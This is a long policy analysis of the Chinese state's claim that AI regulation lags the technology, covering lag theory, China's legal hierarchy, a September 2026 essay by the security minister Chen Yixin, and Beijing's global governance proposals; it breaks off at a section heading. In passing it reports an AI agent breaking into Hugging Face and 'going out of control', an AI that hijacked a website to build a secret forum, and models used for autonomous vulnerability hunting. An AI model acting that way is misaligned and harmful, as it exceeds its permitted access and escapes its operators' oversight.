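# The Chinese government's argument that regulation must keep pace with AI

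## The claim that rules lag behind AI, and who speaks for the Chinese state

The Chinese government promotes artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of growth and national strength. It also warns that the technology is developing faster than laws, ethical norms and institutions can adapt, and that the gap could lead to ethical lapses or people losing control of AI systems. In March 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the General Offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, had already conceded in their *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022) that the institutions for governing research ethics were incomplete and could hardly keep up with fast-moving innovation. Three years later Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, told the Politburo, the party's inner leadership, that AI brings unprecedented opportunities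 and risks. He called for faster work on laws, policies and ethical criteria, according to Xinhua's official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

By then China had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code). It has no general AI law. Whether China's rules have kept pace with AI depends partly on which documents count as rules and whose words count as policy, and neither is obvious from outside the Chinese system.

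### Two accounts of the lag

Governance lag occurs when laws, ethical norms and institutions change more slowly than the technology they govern. Western scholars have explained it in two ways, which lead to different remedies.

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described the "pacing problem" in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a situation in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018) starts from the writer Larry Downes's stronger 2009 claim that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Governance is slow because legislatures have time for only a few subjects a year and often act only after a disaster, agencies must consult and justify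 their decisions, and courts rule on events that are already years old. A statute can also stay in force after the science behind it has changed. In 1958 the US Congress banned food additives that caused cancer in animals, at a time when people thought such substances were rare. Scientists soon had evidence that at least half of all chemicals might cause cancer in animals at very high doses, but Congress did not update the statute until 1996.

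David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described a different difficulty in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote from his book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that by then people and institutions have adjusted their behaviour to the technology, and groups with an interest in its survival obstruct the controls.

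A faster legislature would fix delays in rulemaking, but it would not resolve Collingridge's dilemma, because it may regulate the wrong thing while the serious harms are still unknown.

People who accept that rules lag therefore draw different conclusions. Some, including Xi in his request to the Politburo, want to make rules faster. This clearly appeals where a harm is already visible and only the procedure is slow, but it does little about how little people know early on.

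Others want rules that are easier to change. This was closer to Collingridge's own answer, which was that societies should keep their decisions correctable. Genus and Stirling list some of his methods: keeping several technical options open so that nobody depends on one, preventing a technology from becoming entrenched, and choosing designs whose performance suffers little from mistakes. Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, argues for "soft law", meaning codes, guidelines and other instruments that set expectations without direct legal force. He concedes that it is far from perfect but defends it as better than the alternatives. Chinese officials call adaptable rule-making "agile governance" (*minjie zhili*). In the 2022 Opinions, the General Offices defined it as tracking ethical risks, adjusting norms and methods as those risks change, and responding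 quickly and flexibly. In practice, the phrase has since come to mean rules that officials issue quickly, aim at particular risks and often revise.

The remaining conclusion is to slow the technology until institutions catch up. This would ease both difficulties by giving governments more time to draft rules and learn about harms. The usual objection is that states seldom hold back a technology with great economic or military value, especially when a rival has it too. A government can also accept that rules lag behind AI without agreeing to slow AI down. In his speech to the Politburo, Xi asked for faster laws and also said that China must win superiority in AI.

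### Who speaks, and with what authority

Final authority lies with the party. Article 3 of the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) places all legislation under the party's leadership. Xi's speeches have no legal force, but every ministry has to take direction from them. Only the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, and its Standing Committee, which meets through the year, can pass laws. The State Council issues regulations, which rank below laws, and can change or annul its ministries' rules.

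Most AI rules come from lower levels of the state. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online services and generative AI. It began as a manager of internet content. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces how it extended its reach after 2020 to cybersecurity, data and algorithms. That history helps explain why Chinese AI rules give so much weight to controlling political content. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, works under the CAC's guidance and turns general duties into tests and checklists that companies can follow.

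Several ministries have a role in AI policy alongside the CAC. The Ministry of Science and Technology led AI policy from 2017 until about 2020, and the 2022 Opinions assigned it the daily work of the national ethics commission. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees manufacturers and telecommunications. Ding (2025), in *China's regulation of artificial intelligence*, lists this ministry among the departments that may supervise generative AI services, along with those for economic planning, education, science, police, broadcasting and publishing. Ding regards this division of responsibility as fragmented.

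The order in which agencies sign a joint rule is a clue to their influence at the time. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, signed the 2023 measures for generative AI second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. Singer and Sheehan take this as a sign that growth had become more important relative to control.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs speaks for China abroad. It took part in AI talks with the United States in Geneva in May 2024, and it addresses its proposals to other governments, not to Chinese companies. The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service. A warning from its minister is evidence of how senior officials see a danger, but a different regulator approves chatbots.

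The Politburo does not publish transcripts, so much of what outsiders know about the leadership's views comes from state media. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists, noted that Xinhua's report was the most extensive public account of the April 2025 session. Readers therefore have the leadership's chosen summary of Xi's remarks, but cannot see any disagreement among the members.

Scholars advise the Chinese state but do not decide its policy, though their advice can have considerable influence. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured the Politburo at that session before Xi spoke. In 2023, Chinese academics held roundtables and published objections to the CAC's draft on generative AI, while companies lobbied privately. The final measures reflected many of the experts' suggestions. An article by a well-connected professor can foreshadow policy, but it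 is weaker evidence of the state's position than a ministry's text. Foreign reports that quote such an article as the view of "China" overstate its authority.

### What each kind of document can do

Political weight does not correspond to legal force in this system. The Legislation Law ranks laws above State Council regulations, and those regulations above the departmental rules that ministries and agencies such as the CAC issue. Practice determines the ranking of documents below departmental rules. A separate statute, the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), governs penalties.

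| Document, from strongest to weakest in law | Who issues it | Power to create a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | All kinds; only a law can create crimes or provide for detention |
| State Council regulation | State Council | All administrative penalties short of detention |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies, alone or jointly | Details of penalties already in a law or regulation; where neither exists, only warnings, public criticism and capped fines |
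| Mandatory national standard (prefix GB) | National standards authorities | None of its own; a law or rule can punish a breach |
| Guideline or opinion | Party offices, State Council, ministries | None |
| Recommended national standard (prefix GB/T) | National standards authorities | None |
| Framework | Expert bodies such as TC260 | None |
| Speech or essay | Leaders and ministers | None |

Article 16 of the penalty law allows only laws, regulations and government rules to establish administrative penalties, so documents ranking below departmental rules cannot do so. Under Article 38, a penalty without a legal basis is invalid. The 2022 Opinions, for example, come from the top of the party and the government but still depend on other texts for enforcement. They list sanctions for ethical violations, from recovering research funds to barring people from state-funded projects, but require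 the responsible authorities to impose them in accordance with law.

Standards are harder to classify. Ding's list of Chinese AI standards includes a mandatory one on labelling AI-generated content and a recommended one on the basic security of generative AI services. A company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring the recommended standard. But a provider whose service could shape public opinion must register it with the CAC through a filing (*bei'an*), which in practice works as a review before launch. If the reviewers judge the service against a recommended standard, the provider has little choice but to follow it.

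Who issued a Chinese government document is a better guide to its rank than its title. Ding classes the CAC's measures as "regulations", as much English-language writing does, but in Chinese law they are departmental rules. According to NPC Observer, a website that follows Chinese lawmaking, even a statute passed by the legislature is occasionally titled "measures" or "rules". Within a single type of document, however, the wording of the title can indicate authority. The Ministry of Science and Technology titled its July 2021 draft "Guiding Opinions" and the final 2022 text "Opinions", and a note to the English translation treats the change as a step down in authority.

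The ranking affects how quickly each kind of measure can be adopted. A bill before the Standing Committee normally goes through three readings, which usually takes six to fourteen months according to NPC Observer, not counting the work before the first reading. Two readings are enough when the parties broadly agree, and one can be enough in an emergency or for a narrow bill. A ministerial meeting decides on a departmental rule, and the head of the department signs it. When a subject falls under more than one department, the departments can issue a rule together or ask the State Council for a regulation.

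Departmental rules are the quicker instrument but also the weaker one. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a departmental rule must implement a higher-level measure, and without such a basis it may not add to the duties of citizens or companies or enlarge the issuing department's powers. The CAC has worked within this limit by basing its AI rules on older statutes, chiefly the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which also provide heavier penalties. This works when a new problem resembles an old one, but some questions have no close precedent, such as who is legally the driver of a driverless car. Ding found in late 2025 that ministries had offered only non-binding guidance on that question.

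### The official vocabulary

The hardest word to translate is *anquan*, which means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies, including threats to the political system). A Chinese text on "AI *anquan*" may concern a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, a stolen database, a banned political opinion or a machine that escapes human control. Until late 2022, the emphasis was overwhelmingly on content. According to Singer and Sheehan, senior academics and experts close to the government began discussing catastrophic risks more widely after ChatGPT appeared.

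"Secure and controllable" (*anquan kekong*) also has two meanings. It can mean that people can direct an AI system and rely on it, or that China controls the technology because foreigners cannot cut off the supply. Xi used both ideas in an April 2025 speech. He called for "autonomously controllable" chips and basic software, which is a demand for self-reliance, and later for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. Readers of official texts therefore have to check which meaning of "controllable" is intended.

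Officials also promise "equal weight to development and security", but the phrase doesn't settle what happens when the two conflict. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, titled an analysis of the 2023 measures with a common party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. On that reading, security (*anquan*) itself becomes a reason for lighter rules. Singer and Sheehan argue that the balance has moved in cycles since 2017, with Beijing loosening control when it feels technologically behind and tightening it when it feels strong. If they are right, some delays that look like institutional slowness are decisions to wait, and the claim that rules lag behind AI does not distinguish between the two.

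Loss of control (*shikong*) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Chinese authors use the term for anything from a faulty software agent to a threat to humanity, so officials who use it do not necessarily have human extinction in mind. An ethical lapse (*lunli shifan*) is conduct or a product that breaks accepted moral norms, for instance by manipulating users or harming minors. The phrase covers more than illegal conduct, so when governance lags behind the technology, officials can use it to condemn a practice that no rule yet forbids.

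### Measuring the delay

Four dates give a workable measure of how long China takes to respond to a new kind of AI product: when the product reached the public, when regulators published a draft rule, when the rule took effect, and when it was first known to be enforced. The time from release to draft reflects how quickly regulators noticed a problem and settled on an approach. The time from draft to effect goes to consultation, bargaining between agencies and giving companies notice. The time from effect to first known enforcement is the best available sign of whether the rule affects conduct.

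Measuring the delay requires a judgement about when it began. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but did not offer it in mainland China, where Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023. The CAC's draft on generative AI followed in April, about five months after ChatGPT's release and one month after Ernie Bot's. The domestic launch is usually the fairer starting point for a Chinese rule, though the foreign launch shows how much warning regulators had.

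Enforcement dates are even less certain, hence the word "known". Under Article 33 of the penalty law, authorities impose no penalty for a minor violation that the offender corrects in time and that does no harm, and they may excuse a slight first offence. A company can therefore change its product after a phone call from the regulator and leave no public record. If no case is on record, the rule may have gone unenforced, or everyone may have obeyed it.

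The measure also assumes that no existing law covers a new product, which is rarely true. Chinese statutes on data and personal information already applied to chatbots when they appeared, so the wait for a dedicated rule overstates the time without any law. Some products, such as driverless cars, still have no dedicated rule and therefore no end date to record. Leaving them out would make the system look faster than it is.

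Above all, the speed at which a rule is issued does not show whether it is any good. A regulator can publish within weeks and produce something vague, unworkable or aimed at the wrong harm, while a slower one may have used the time to learn. The CAC's rule on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, has both stronger and weaker provisions. Singer and Sheehan credit the early algorithm rules with pushing platforms to let users switch off personalised recommendations, but judge the duty to "actively transmit positive energy" too vague to enforce. Both provisions took effect on the same day, so measuring how long they took to arrive would not distinguish between them.

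## The state security minister's essay of September 2026

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on AI in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's magazine. He wrote that AI has developed so quickly that laws, ethical principles and governance mechanisms keep falling behind. A Bloomberg report, published in Business Standard as *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), called the essay one of Beijing's most detailed warnings yet about the technology.

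In David Cowhig's translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen opens by calling AI the main arena of global technological competition, then goes through eight points of Xi's guidance before turning to the risks. The first point is that AI is a strategic industry. The second is that China should mobilise resources nationwide and rely on itself, with innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the "baseline requirement". The third is that the purpose of the technology is people's well-being.

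### Six risks

Chen's statement about lagging rules is one clause in a list of six risks. Jinrongjie's *AI Development Brings Six Major Risks and Challenges* (2026), an article on a Chinese finance portal, reprints the list in the original.

| Risk, in Chen's order | Evidence or examples he gives | Where he places the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts that spread political rumours; over 500 million users of AI products in China by June 2026 | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
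| Cyberattack and defence | Two named American models; automated discovery of software flaws | Some countries and organisations |
| Theft and leaks of secrets | AI-assisted data collection by spies; Chinese users who put sensitive data into foreign AI products; insecure "lobster" agents | Foreign intelligence services, careless users, faulty software |
| Unbalanced technological development | Trade blacklists, technology controls, monopolised standards, closed-source products | Countries that lead in AI |
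| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, misuse of personal information, unclear responsibility for automated decisions, lagging rules | The technology and the institutions around it |
| Warfare | Military AI in the US-Israeli war with Iran | Whoever has the better algorithms |

The clause on lagging rules comes under the fifth risk and takes up well under a tenth of the list. Chen writes that fast development has broken through the traditional frameworks for governing technology, so existing rules "frequently lag" (*pinpin zhihou*) in practice and the state struggles to build effective constraints. *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), an English summary in the state newspaper China Daily, could give foreign readers a different impression. Its editors put the outpaced laws in the subheading and left out the names of the American models and the war in Iran.

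Chen's figures show how widely people use AI, but they don't show that any particular law has fallen behind, and he doesn't list one. Besides the 500 million users, he reports that Chinese AI services process more than 140 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). That is about 280,000 tokens per user per day, far more than most people read or type, so much of the traffic probably comes from businesses and automated software. The figures do make it plausible that a harmful product would reach many people before a regulator acted.

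In the first half of 2026, police investigated more than 170 cases of online rumours made with AI tools and took action against more than 190 people, according to CCTV's *Police Take Measures against Crimes Using New Technology* (2026). Officials described these cases as disturbing public order. It is unclear from the totals how many involved the hostile forces that Chen blames for political rumours. The number of cases is small for a country with 500 million users, although the police may have missed many more.

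### The American models and the evidence on hacking

Chen cites two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He says AI now makes it much easier to find flaws in software and to write programs that exploit them. He describes a phase in which machines find flaws on an industrial scale, and AI systems attack and defend against each other without human involvement. He concludes that attackers need less skill and money than before, and that China's critical infrastructure is at serious risk.

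Martin (2026) noted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen cited what the models can do but did not allege that anyone had used them against China. Western governments share the underlying worry. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months. Reports of software vulnerabilities have since reached record levels, but Martin found no proportionate rise in attacks so far. This evidence supports Chen's claims about the models' capabilities more strongly than his claims about harm.

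Chen also did not mention China's own hackers. Days before his essay, Anthropic had described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to search for vulnerabilities autonomously and found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. The company said two of the group's operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The case is good evidence for Chen's claim that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs. It also shows that some of the danger comes from within China, though his wording implies that it all comes from abroad.

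His passage on leaked secrets is more about ordinary conduct inside China. He writes that some users send sensitive information overseas by processing it with foreign AI products. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) reports that his ministry warned in June about "AI relay stations", intermediaries that give users access to many models through one service. The essay also discusses "lobster" agents, the popular name for the open-source agent OpenClaw and similar tools, which spread rapidly in early 2026. Chen complains that outsiders can take remote control of the devices these agents manage, and that the agents leak users' data. Of his examples, this one best fits the idea of governance lag, because a new kind of product with a specific weakness reached the public within months.

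Most of the list is older than these products, and the new essay fits AI into a view of national security that Chen already held. In a 2023 article for the same magazine, he warned of cyberattacks, data leaks, disinformation and AI-driven "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to shape what a population believes. Liu's report for the South China Morning Post, *AI, data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*, quotes him calling the vulnerability of critical infrastructure "our biggest hidden risk". The passage on war closely follows an article he published in April 2026 in *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal. In a passage quoted by the consultancy Trivium China (2026), that article lists the uses of AI in the Iran conflict in almost the same terms.

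### What Chen wants the state to do

Chen's remedies are these, in China Daily's account:

- specific laws and regulations, introduced faster, on AI research, development, application and oversight;
- a supervision platform for AI security that monitors risks and gives early warning;
- stronger security reviews;
- closer coordination between government departments;
- more research on where AI is heading, and on its basic principles and key technologies, including computing chips and software.

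Chen also wants fair and open international rules, and he opposes "technological barriers". Caixin's *State Security Minister Chen Yixin Writes on AI Governance* (2026) presented the programme as part of the reforms of the national security system in the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), which makes AI one field of security work among several.

Only the first remedy directly closes a gap in the law. The platform addresses Collingridge's dilemma because, if it worked, officials would see a new danger sooner and could draft a rule while the product was still new. Coordination addresses the complaint that responsibility for AI is scattered across ministries, though China Daily did not report which agency would run the platform or make the final decisions.

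Security reviews give regulators time in a different way, by holding back a product until someone has checked it. China already requires them for public chatbots, and it is unclear how much further they would reach. Research on chips and software does not help the rules catch up. It is a response to foreign export controls, and if it succeeds, Chinese AI will advance faster and lawmakers will have more to catch up with. Chen presents these measures as one system, and they do belong together as protection against foreign pressure, but they partly work against each other as a way to help regulation keep pace with AI.

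Chen had also favoured early warning in an earlier *Qiushi* article, *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (2026), which set out a general programme for the security services. According to Trivium China, he wanted their work to move "from reactive response toward early warning, rapid response, and proactive shaping". A supervision platform applies that programme to AI.

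### Where the language comes from

Senior officials had been preparing this argument for at least twenty months. In January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI could be Ali Baba's treasure cave or Pandora's box. He compared safety measures to a car's brakes, since a driver who doubts the brakes cannot accelerate with confidence.

Xi joined the two aims at the Politburo's study session in April 2025. Besides faster lawmaking, he called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which reappear in Chen's supervision platform. Chen's essay opens by quoting the same speech but leaves out the start of Xi's sentence. Zhu Qichao's *AI Empowerment of National Security* quotes the sentence in full, beginning "We must face the gaps squarely, redouble our efforts". Xi meant China's gaps in basic theory and core technologies.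 He was concerned both that Chinese technology lagged behind its foreign rivals and that Chinese rules lagged behind the technology. Measures to help the technology catch up can leave the rules further behind.

Zhang Xin used the terms "ethical lapses" and "loss of control" together in a commentary explaining Xi's remarks for Huanqiu, the website of the party-owned *Global Times*. Neither term appears in the official summary of that session. The commentary, *How to Firmly Grasp the Initiative in AI Governance*, lists algorithmic bias, data misuse, privacy leaks, deepfakes and lost jobs, and ends with "ethical lapses and even technological loss of control" (*lunli shifan naizhi jishu shikong*). The word *naizhi*, "and even", marks loss of control as the most extreme risk on the list. Zhang warns that such risks could disturb economic and social order and perhaps threaten national security,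 but does not describe how an AI system would escape its operators' control.

In early 2026 Xi used both terms at another Politburo study session, the twenty-fourth of the current term. *A New Tide of Intelligence, Calm Waters Protected* (2026), *China Cyberspace*'s review of China's cybersecurity work, quotes him telling members to prepare in advance for "technological loss of control, ethical lapses, data misuse and other new risks". This doesn't prove that Zhang influenced him, since both may have drawn on phrases already common among officials and scholars. But by 2026 the party's leader had backed the pairing, and loss of control had moved from the end of the list to the front.

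Xi returned to the subject at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where he asked how governance could keep up when technology challenges ethics. Xinhua's *Strengthen Risk Awareness, Ensure Safety and Controllability* (2026) reports that he wanted timely improvements to measures against loss of control, and wanted AI to always remain under human control. Chen praised Xi's guidance at length two months later, but neither "loss of control" nor "ethical lapses" appears in Chen's six risks.

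### Is speed the reason for the lag?

With the rhetoric removed, Chen's case for new rules runs roughly as follows:

1. AI develops and spreads faster than China's laws, ethical principles and governance mechanisms change.
2. Because of this difference in speed, existing rules often fail to restrain harmful uses of AI.
3. Those uses threaten the political system, infrastructure, secrets and social order.
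4. Specific laws, monitoring and reviews would restrain them better, without costing China the benefits of AI.
5. China should therefore put these measures in place quickly while it continues to develop AI.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but Chen describes the speed as if the state had no part in it. In 2025 the State Council launched the "AI Plus" initiative, which Cowhig describes as a strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life. The 500 million users are therefore partly a result of policy. A government that encourages schools, hospitals and factories to adopt AI before the relevant rules exist has chosen, at least implicitly, to accept some lag in regulation.

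The argument depends mostly on its second premise, and the evidence for that premise is mixed. Zou Xuegeng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, gives good examples of a lag that faster legislation could not remove. In *Using Cybersecurity Law to Safeguard the Healthy Development of AI* (2026), an article for the party newspaper *Guangming Daily*, Zou explains that hidden labels help investigators trace fake audio and video, but the tools for defeating them keep improving. Courts will also have to weigh how autonomous and how transparent a system was, and the meaning of those tests will become clear only as cases accumulate.

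Other delays have little to do with speed. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had an unofficial model AI law ready in August 2023 (DigiChina translation, 2023), and by 2024 scholars had produced competing proposals. According to an editors' note to Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Law* (2024), a forum in a Chinese university journal, most academics favoured faster legislation but disagreed considerably about the law's aims, structure and particular rules. Legislators could have taken up one of these texts, but the general law remains unfinished, so drafting was evidently not the obstacle.

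Zou presents the step-by-step approach as China's method. The state starts from existing law, adds detail through departmental rules, court guidance and trials, and then amends the statutes based on experience. This is a respectable answer to Collingridge, because a state that waits can learn which harms are real before it fixes its rules in a statute, but it is still a decision to wait. No published document records the leadership deciding to postpone a general law for this reason, so this explanation is inferred from the pattern, and scholarly disagreement may also explain part of the delay.

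Existing rules also gave authorities more power to deal with AI than the second premise suggests. Chen complains that automated decisions make it hard to assign responsibility, but six days before his essay, the Supreme People's Court had published an opinion on AI disputes. According to Zou, the opinion generally makes liability depend on fault and sets out what judges should consider. CCTV reported that police carried out more than 600 inspections of AI services in the first half of 2026 and took over 30 enforcement actions, including warnings, orders to correct problems and shutdowns. These steps may be too few or too late, but they show that Chinese authorities can act on AI without waiting for a new statute.

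Chen's fourth premise fails for many of the risks he lists. Chinese law can regulate a company that sells an insecure agent or an employee who pastes a confidential file into a foreign chatbot, but it has no practical power over an American export control, a foreign spy agency's data mining or a rival army's targeting software. Faster legislation at home would help most with the fifth risk and with parts of the first and third. For the rest, China would need better defences, counter-intelligence, diplomacy or technology of its own, even if its AI laws were up to date.

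The speed of AI development explains why any Chinese rule on AI will need frequent revision, but it explains much less well why the state has relied on narrow rules for years while promoting the technology everywhere. By naming speed as the cause, Chen presents his government's own policy choice as something outside its control.

### Enemies, the political system and AI out of control

All six risks except the fifth, on social governance, involve a hostile power, a foreign competitor or war. The first is to political security, where Chen says he fears that rumours and manufactured anger will endanger the party's system and ideology. Bloomberg concluded that he sees AI risk mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry, and the Chinese text supports this.

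None of the six dangers in Chen's essay involves an AI system acting against the people who run it, though several come close. Automated cyberattacks could proceed without a human at each step, but a person still launches them. Owners can lose control of "lobster" agents, but the danger Chen describes is that another person takes over. Opaque algorithms make mistakes harder to find and correct, which is a control problem in a weak sense. The broadest Chinese usage of *shikong* (loss of control) might cover these cases, but Chen doesn't use the word for them.

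Chen had better examples available. The *China Cyberspace* review, which appeared two days after his essay, describes an AI agent breaking into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing open-source AI, in July 2026. According to the magazine, OpenAI later admitted that one of its internal models had gone out of control and carried out the break-in. It also reports that in August OpenAI slowed some work on its Astra model after internal tests suggested that the model might reach the company's "critical" risk threshold. The magazine drew a patriotic lesson from the break-in, because a Chinese open-source model helped Hugging Face after American closed models had refused. The episode would have both supported Chen's case against closed-source systems and shown a real loss of control.

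Officials could also discuss loss of control openly. The CAC's new safety governance framework, published the day after Chen's essay, names it as a core risk. On 17 September, Chen's ministry released details of a case that China News Service headlined *AI "Hijacks" Website and Secretly Builds "Underground Forum"* (2026), presenting the AI itself as the culprit. The most likely reason Chen emphasizes the use of AI by spies and enemies is that he heads a counter-espionage service.

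His order of priorities also matches much of China's existing regulation. The 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites the overthrow of the state. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, a critical American analysis, calls information control a core design requirement of China's model of AI governance. By that standard, an AI system that writes a persuasive attack on the party at its user's request is a security failure, even though nobody has lost control of it.

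In *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, Rao (2026) reported for Semafor that Beijing was rejecting American calls to slow AI development at about the same time. According to Bloomberg, Chen's essay does not mention those calls. Its remedies could still help with dangers he did not discuss. A monitoring platform built to detect foreign hacking agents could also detect a Chinese agent that ignores its instructions, provided engineers design it to record what agents do as well as who sent them. Reviewing a chatbot's political answers would not detect such an agent.

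## China's proposals for world AI governance, 2023 to 2026

Chinese officials make the same argument to foreign governments, but to them they say that world governance is lagging behind AI, and they propose a framework centred on the United Nations. Yao and colleagues (2026), at Fudan University in Shanghai, set out the reasoning most fully. In *Trends in Global AI Governance*, they attribute the lag to both the pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma.

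They also write that the major technological powers, including China and the United States, tend to hold off on legislation to leave room for innovation. If they are right, world governance lags partly because the states best placed to speed it up have chosen to wait.

China's foreign policy on AI also addresses the way developing countries are falling behind in computing power, data, skilled people and models that work in their own languages. Chinese proposals treat this, like the lag in regulation, as a failure of global governance, but the two problems need different remedies. Training officials in Laos to use AI may help Laos a great deal, but it won't speed up the writing of rules for the most capable models.

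### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The foreign ministry's text (2023) has eleven clauses.

| Clause | What China proposes | Who would mainly have to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People first | AI should serve human welfare, on condition that it protects public safety and respects people's rights and interests | Everyone, in general terms |
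| 2. Sovereignty | Suppliers of AI obey the law of the countries they sell to; nobody uses AI to interfere in another state's affairs | AI exporters and their governments |
| 3. AI for good | States apply international law, stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI, and are prudent with military AI | States, "especially major countries" |
| 4. Equality | Every state may develop AI, whatever its size or political system; no exclusive blocs, technological monopolies or cut supply chains | Chiefly the United States and its allies |
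| 5. Testing and control | Tests and grading by risk, agile governance, AI always under human control | Regulators and developers |
| 6. Privacy | Gradual improvement of laws on personal and data security | Governments |
| 7. Fairness | No bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or sex | Developers |
| 8. Ethics first | Ethical guidelines, reviews and accountability | Governments and developers |
| 9. Participation | Step-by-step progress by consensus, while tracking the technology | Governments, companies and experts |
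| 10. Technical tools | Use of AI to guard against the risks of AI | Researchers |
| 11. Developing countries | A greater say, more aid, and talks within the UN on an international AI governance body | Rich countries and the UN |

Any government could accept the clause on putting people first, because it offers no way to settle conflicts between public safety and individual rights. The clause on respecting sovereignty has more practical content. A small country could invoke it against a foreign platform that ignores its privacy law. A government could also invoke it against a foreign chatbot that criticises its leaders, because the clause opposes using AI to manipulate opinion or disturb another country's "social order" and defines neither term.

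The initiative's clause on testing comes closest to addressing the problem of lagging rules. If regulators grade AI systems by risk, they can place a new product in an existing grade and apply the duties that go with it, rather than write a new rule for every product. China also wants developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and to build AI that others can audit and trace. But the initiative does not specify who would run the tests, which results would count as too dangerous, or what would happen to a system that failed.

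The opposition to monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" is aimed at the United States, which had tightened its export controls on AI chips the day before Xi's announcement. Poorer countries also have reason to fear that a dispute between other countries will cut off their access to the technology, but China would gain more than most if the controls ended.

China's preference for gradual consensus also makes it harder for regulation to keep pace with AI. Consensus protects weaker states from rules they had no part in writing, but it lets any large state delay an agreement.

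### From Bletchley to the United Nations

Two weeks later, at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration created no binding duties, but by signing it China endorsed a view of the danger that is absent from its own initiative, which mentions neither frontier models nor catastrophe.

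Later summits gave less attention to that danger. Yao and colleagues point out that the 2025 Paris and 2026 India summits favoured development, innovation and investment, and that Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes. They present this as a Western retreat from safety. Yet they also advise China to put development at the core of AI governance and keep it from becoming a security issue.

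At the UN, China concentrated on capacity building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use and govern AI. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's nonbinding resolution on the subject by consensus, with 143 states as sponsors. The resolution was easier to support than a limit on AI would have been, because it offers countries help without restricting what they do.

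China has followed up on the resolution in several international forums. China and Zambia co-chair a UN group on AI capacity building, and more than 120 representatives attended the group's meeting in May 2026, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026). The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian grouping that includes China and Russia, also cited the resolution in its September 2025 declaration, which is reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

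Most governments seem to share China's priorities. The UN received more than 1,500 submissions for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments put capacity building first. A programme built around training and access is therefore popular with governments, but its popularity is little evidence of whether it would control the most capable models.

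China told a UN weapons conference in December 2021 that weapon systems must stay under human control and that people must be able to stop them at any time. The 2023 initiative has one sentence on military AI, which asks all states, especially major powers, to be prudent and responsible. China defines the weapons it objects to very narrowly. Its 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons counted only those that, among other conditions, nobody can stop once they have started, so a weapon with a working off switch would fall outside the definition. The talks began in 2014 and have produced nothing binding, partly because a few states can block a consensus. Yao and colleagues argue that declaring a weapon to be under human control is not enough, because in many systems the person only gives formal approval and has little chance to intervene.

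### The 2025 action plan and WAICO

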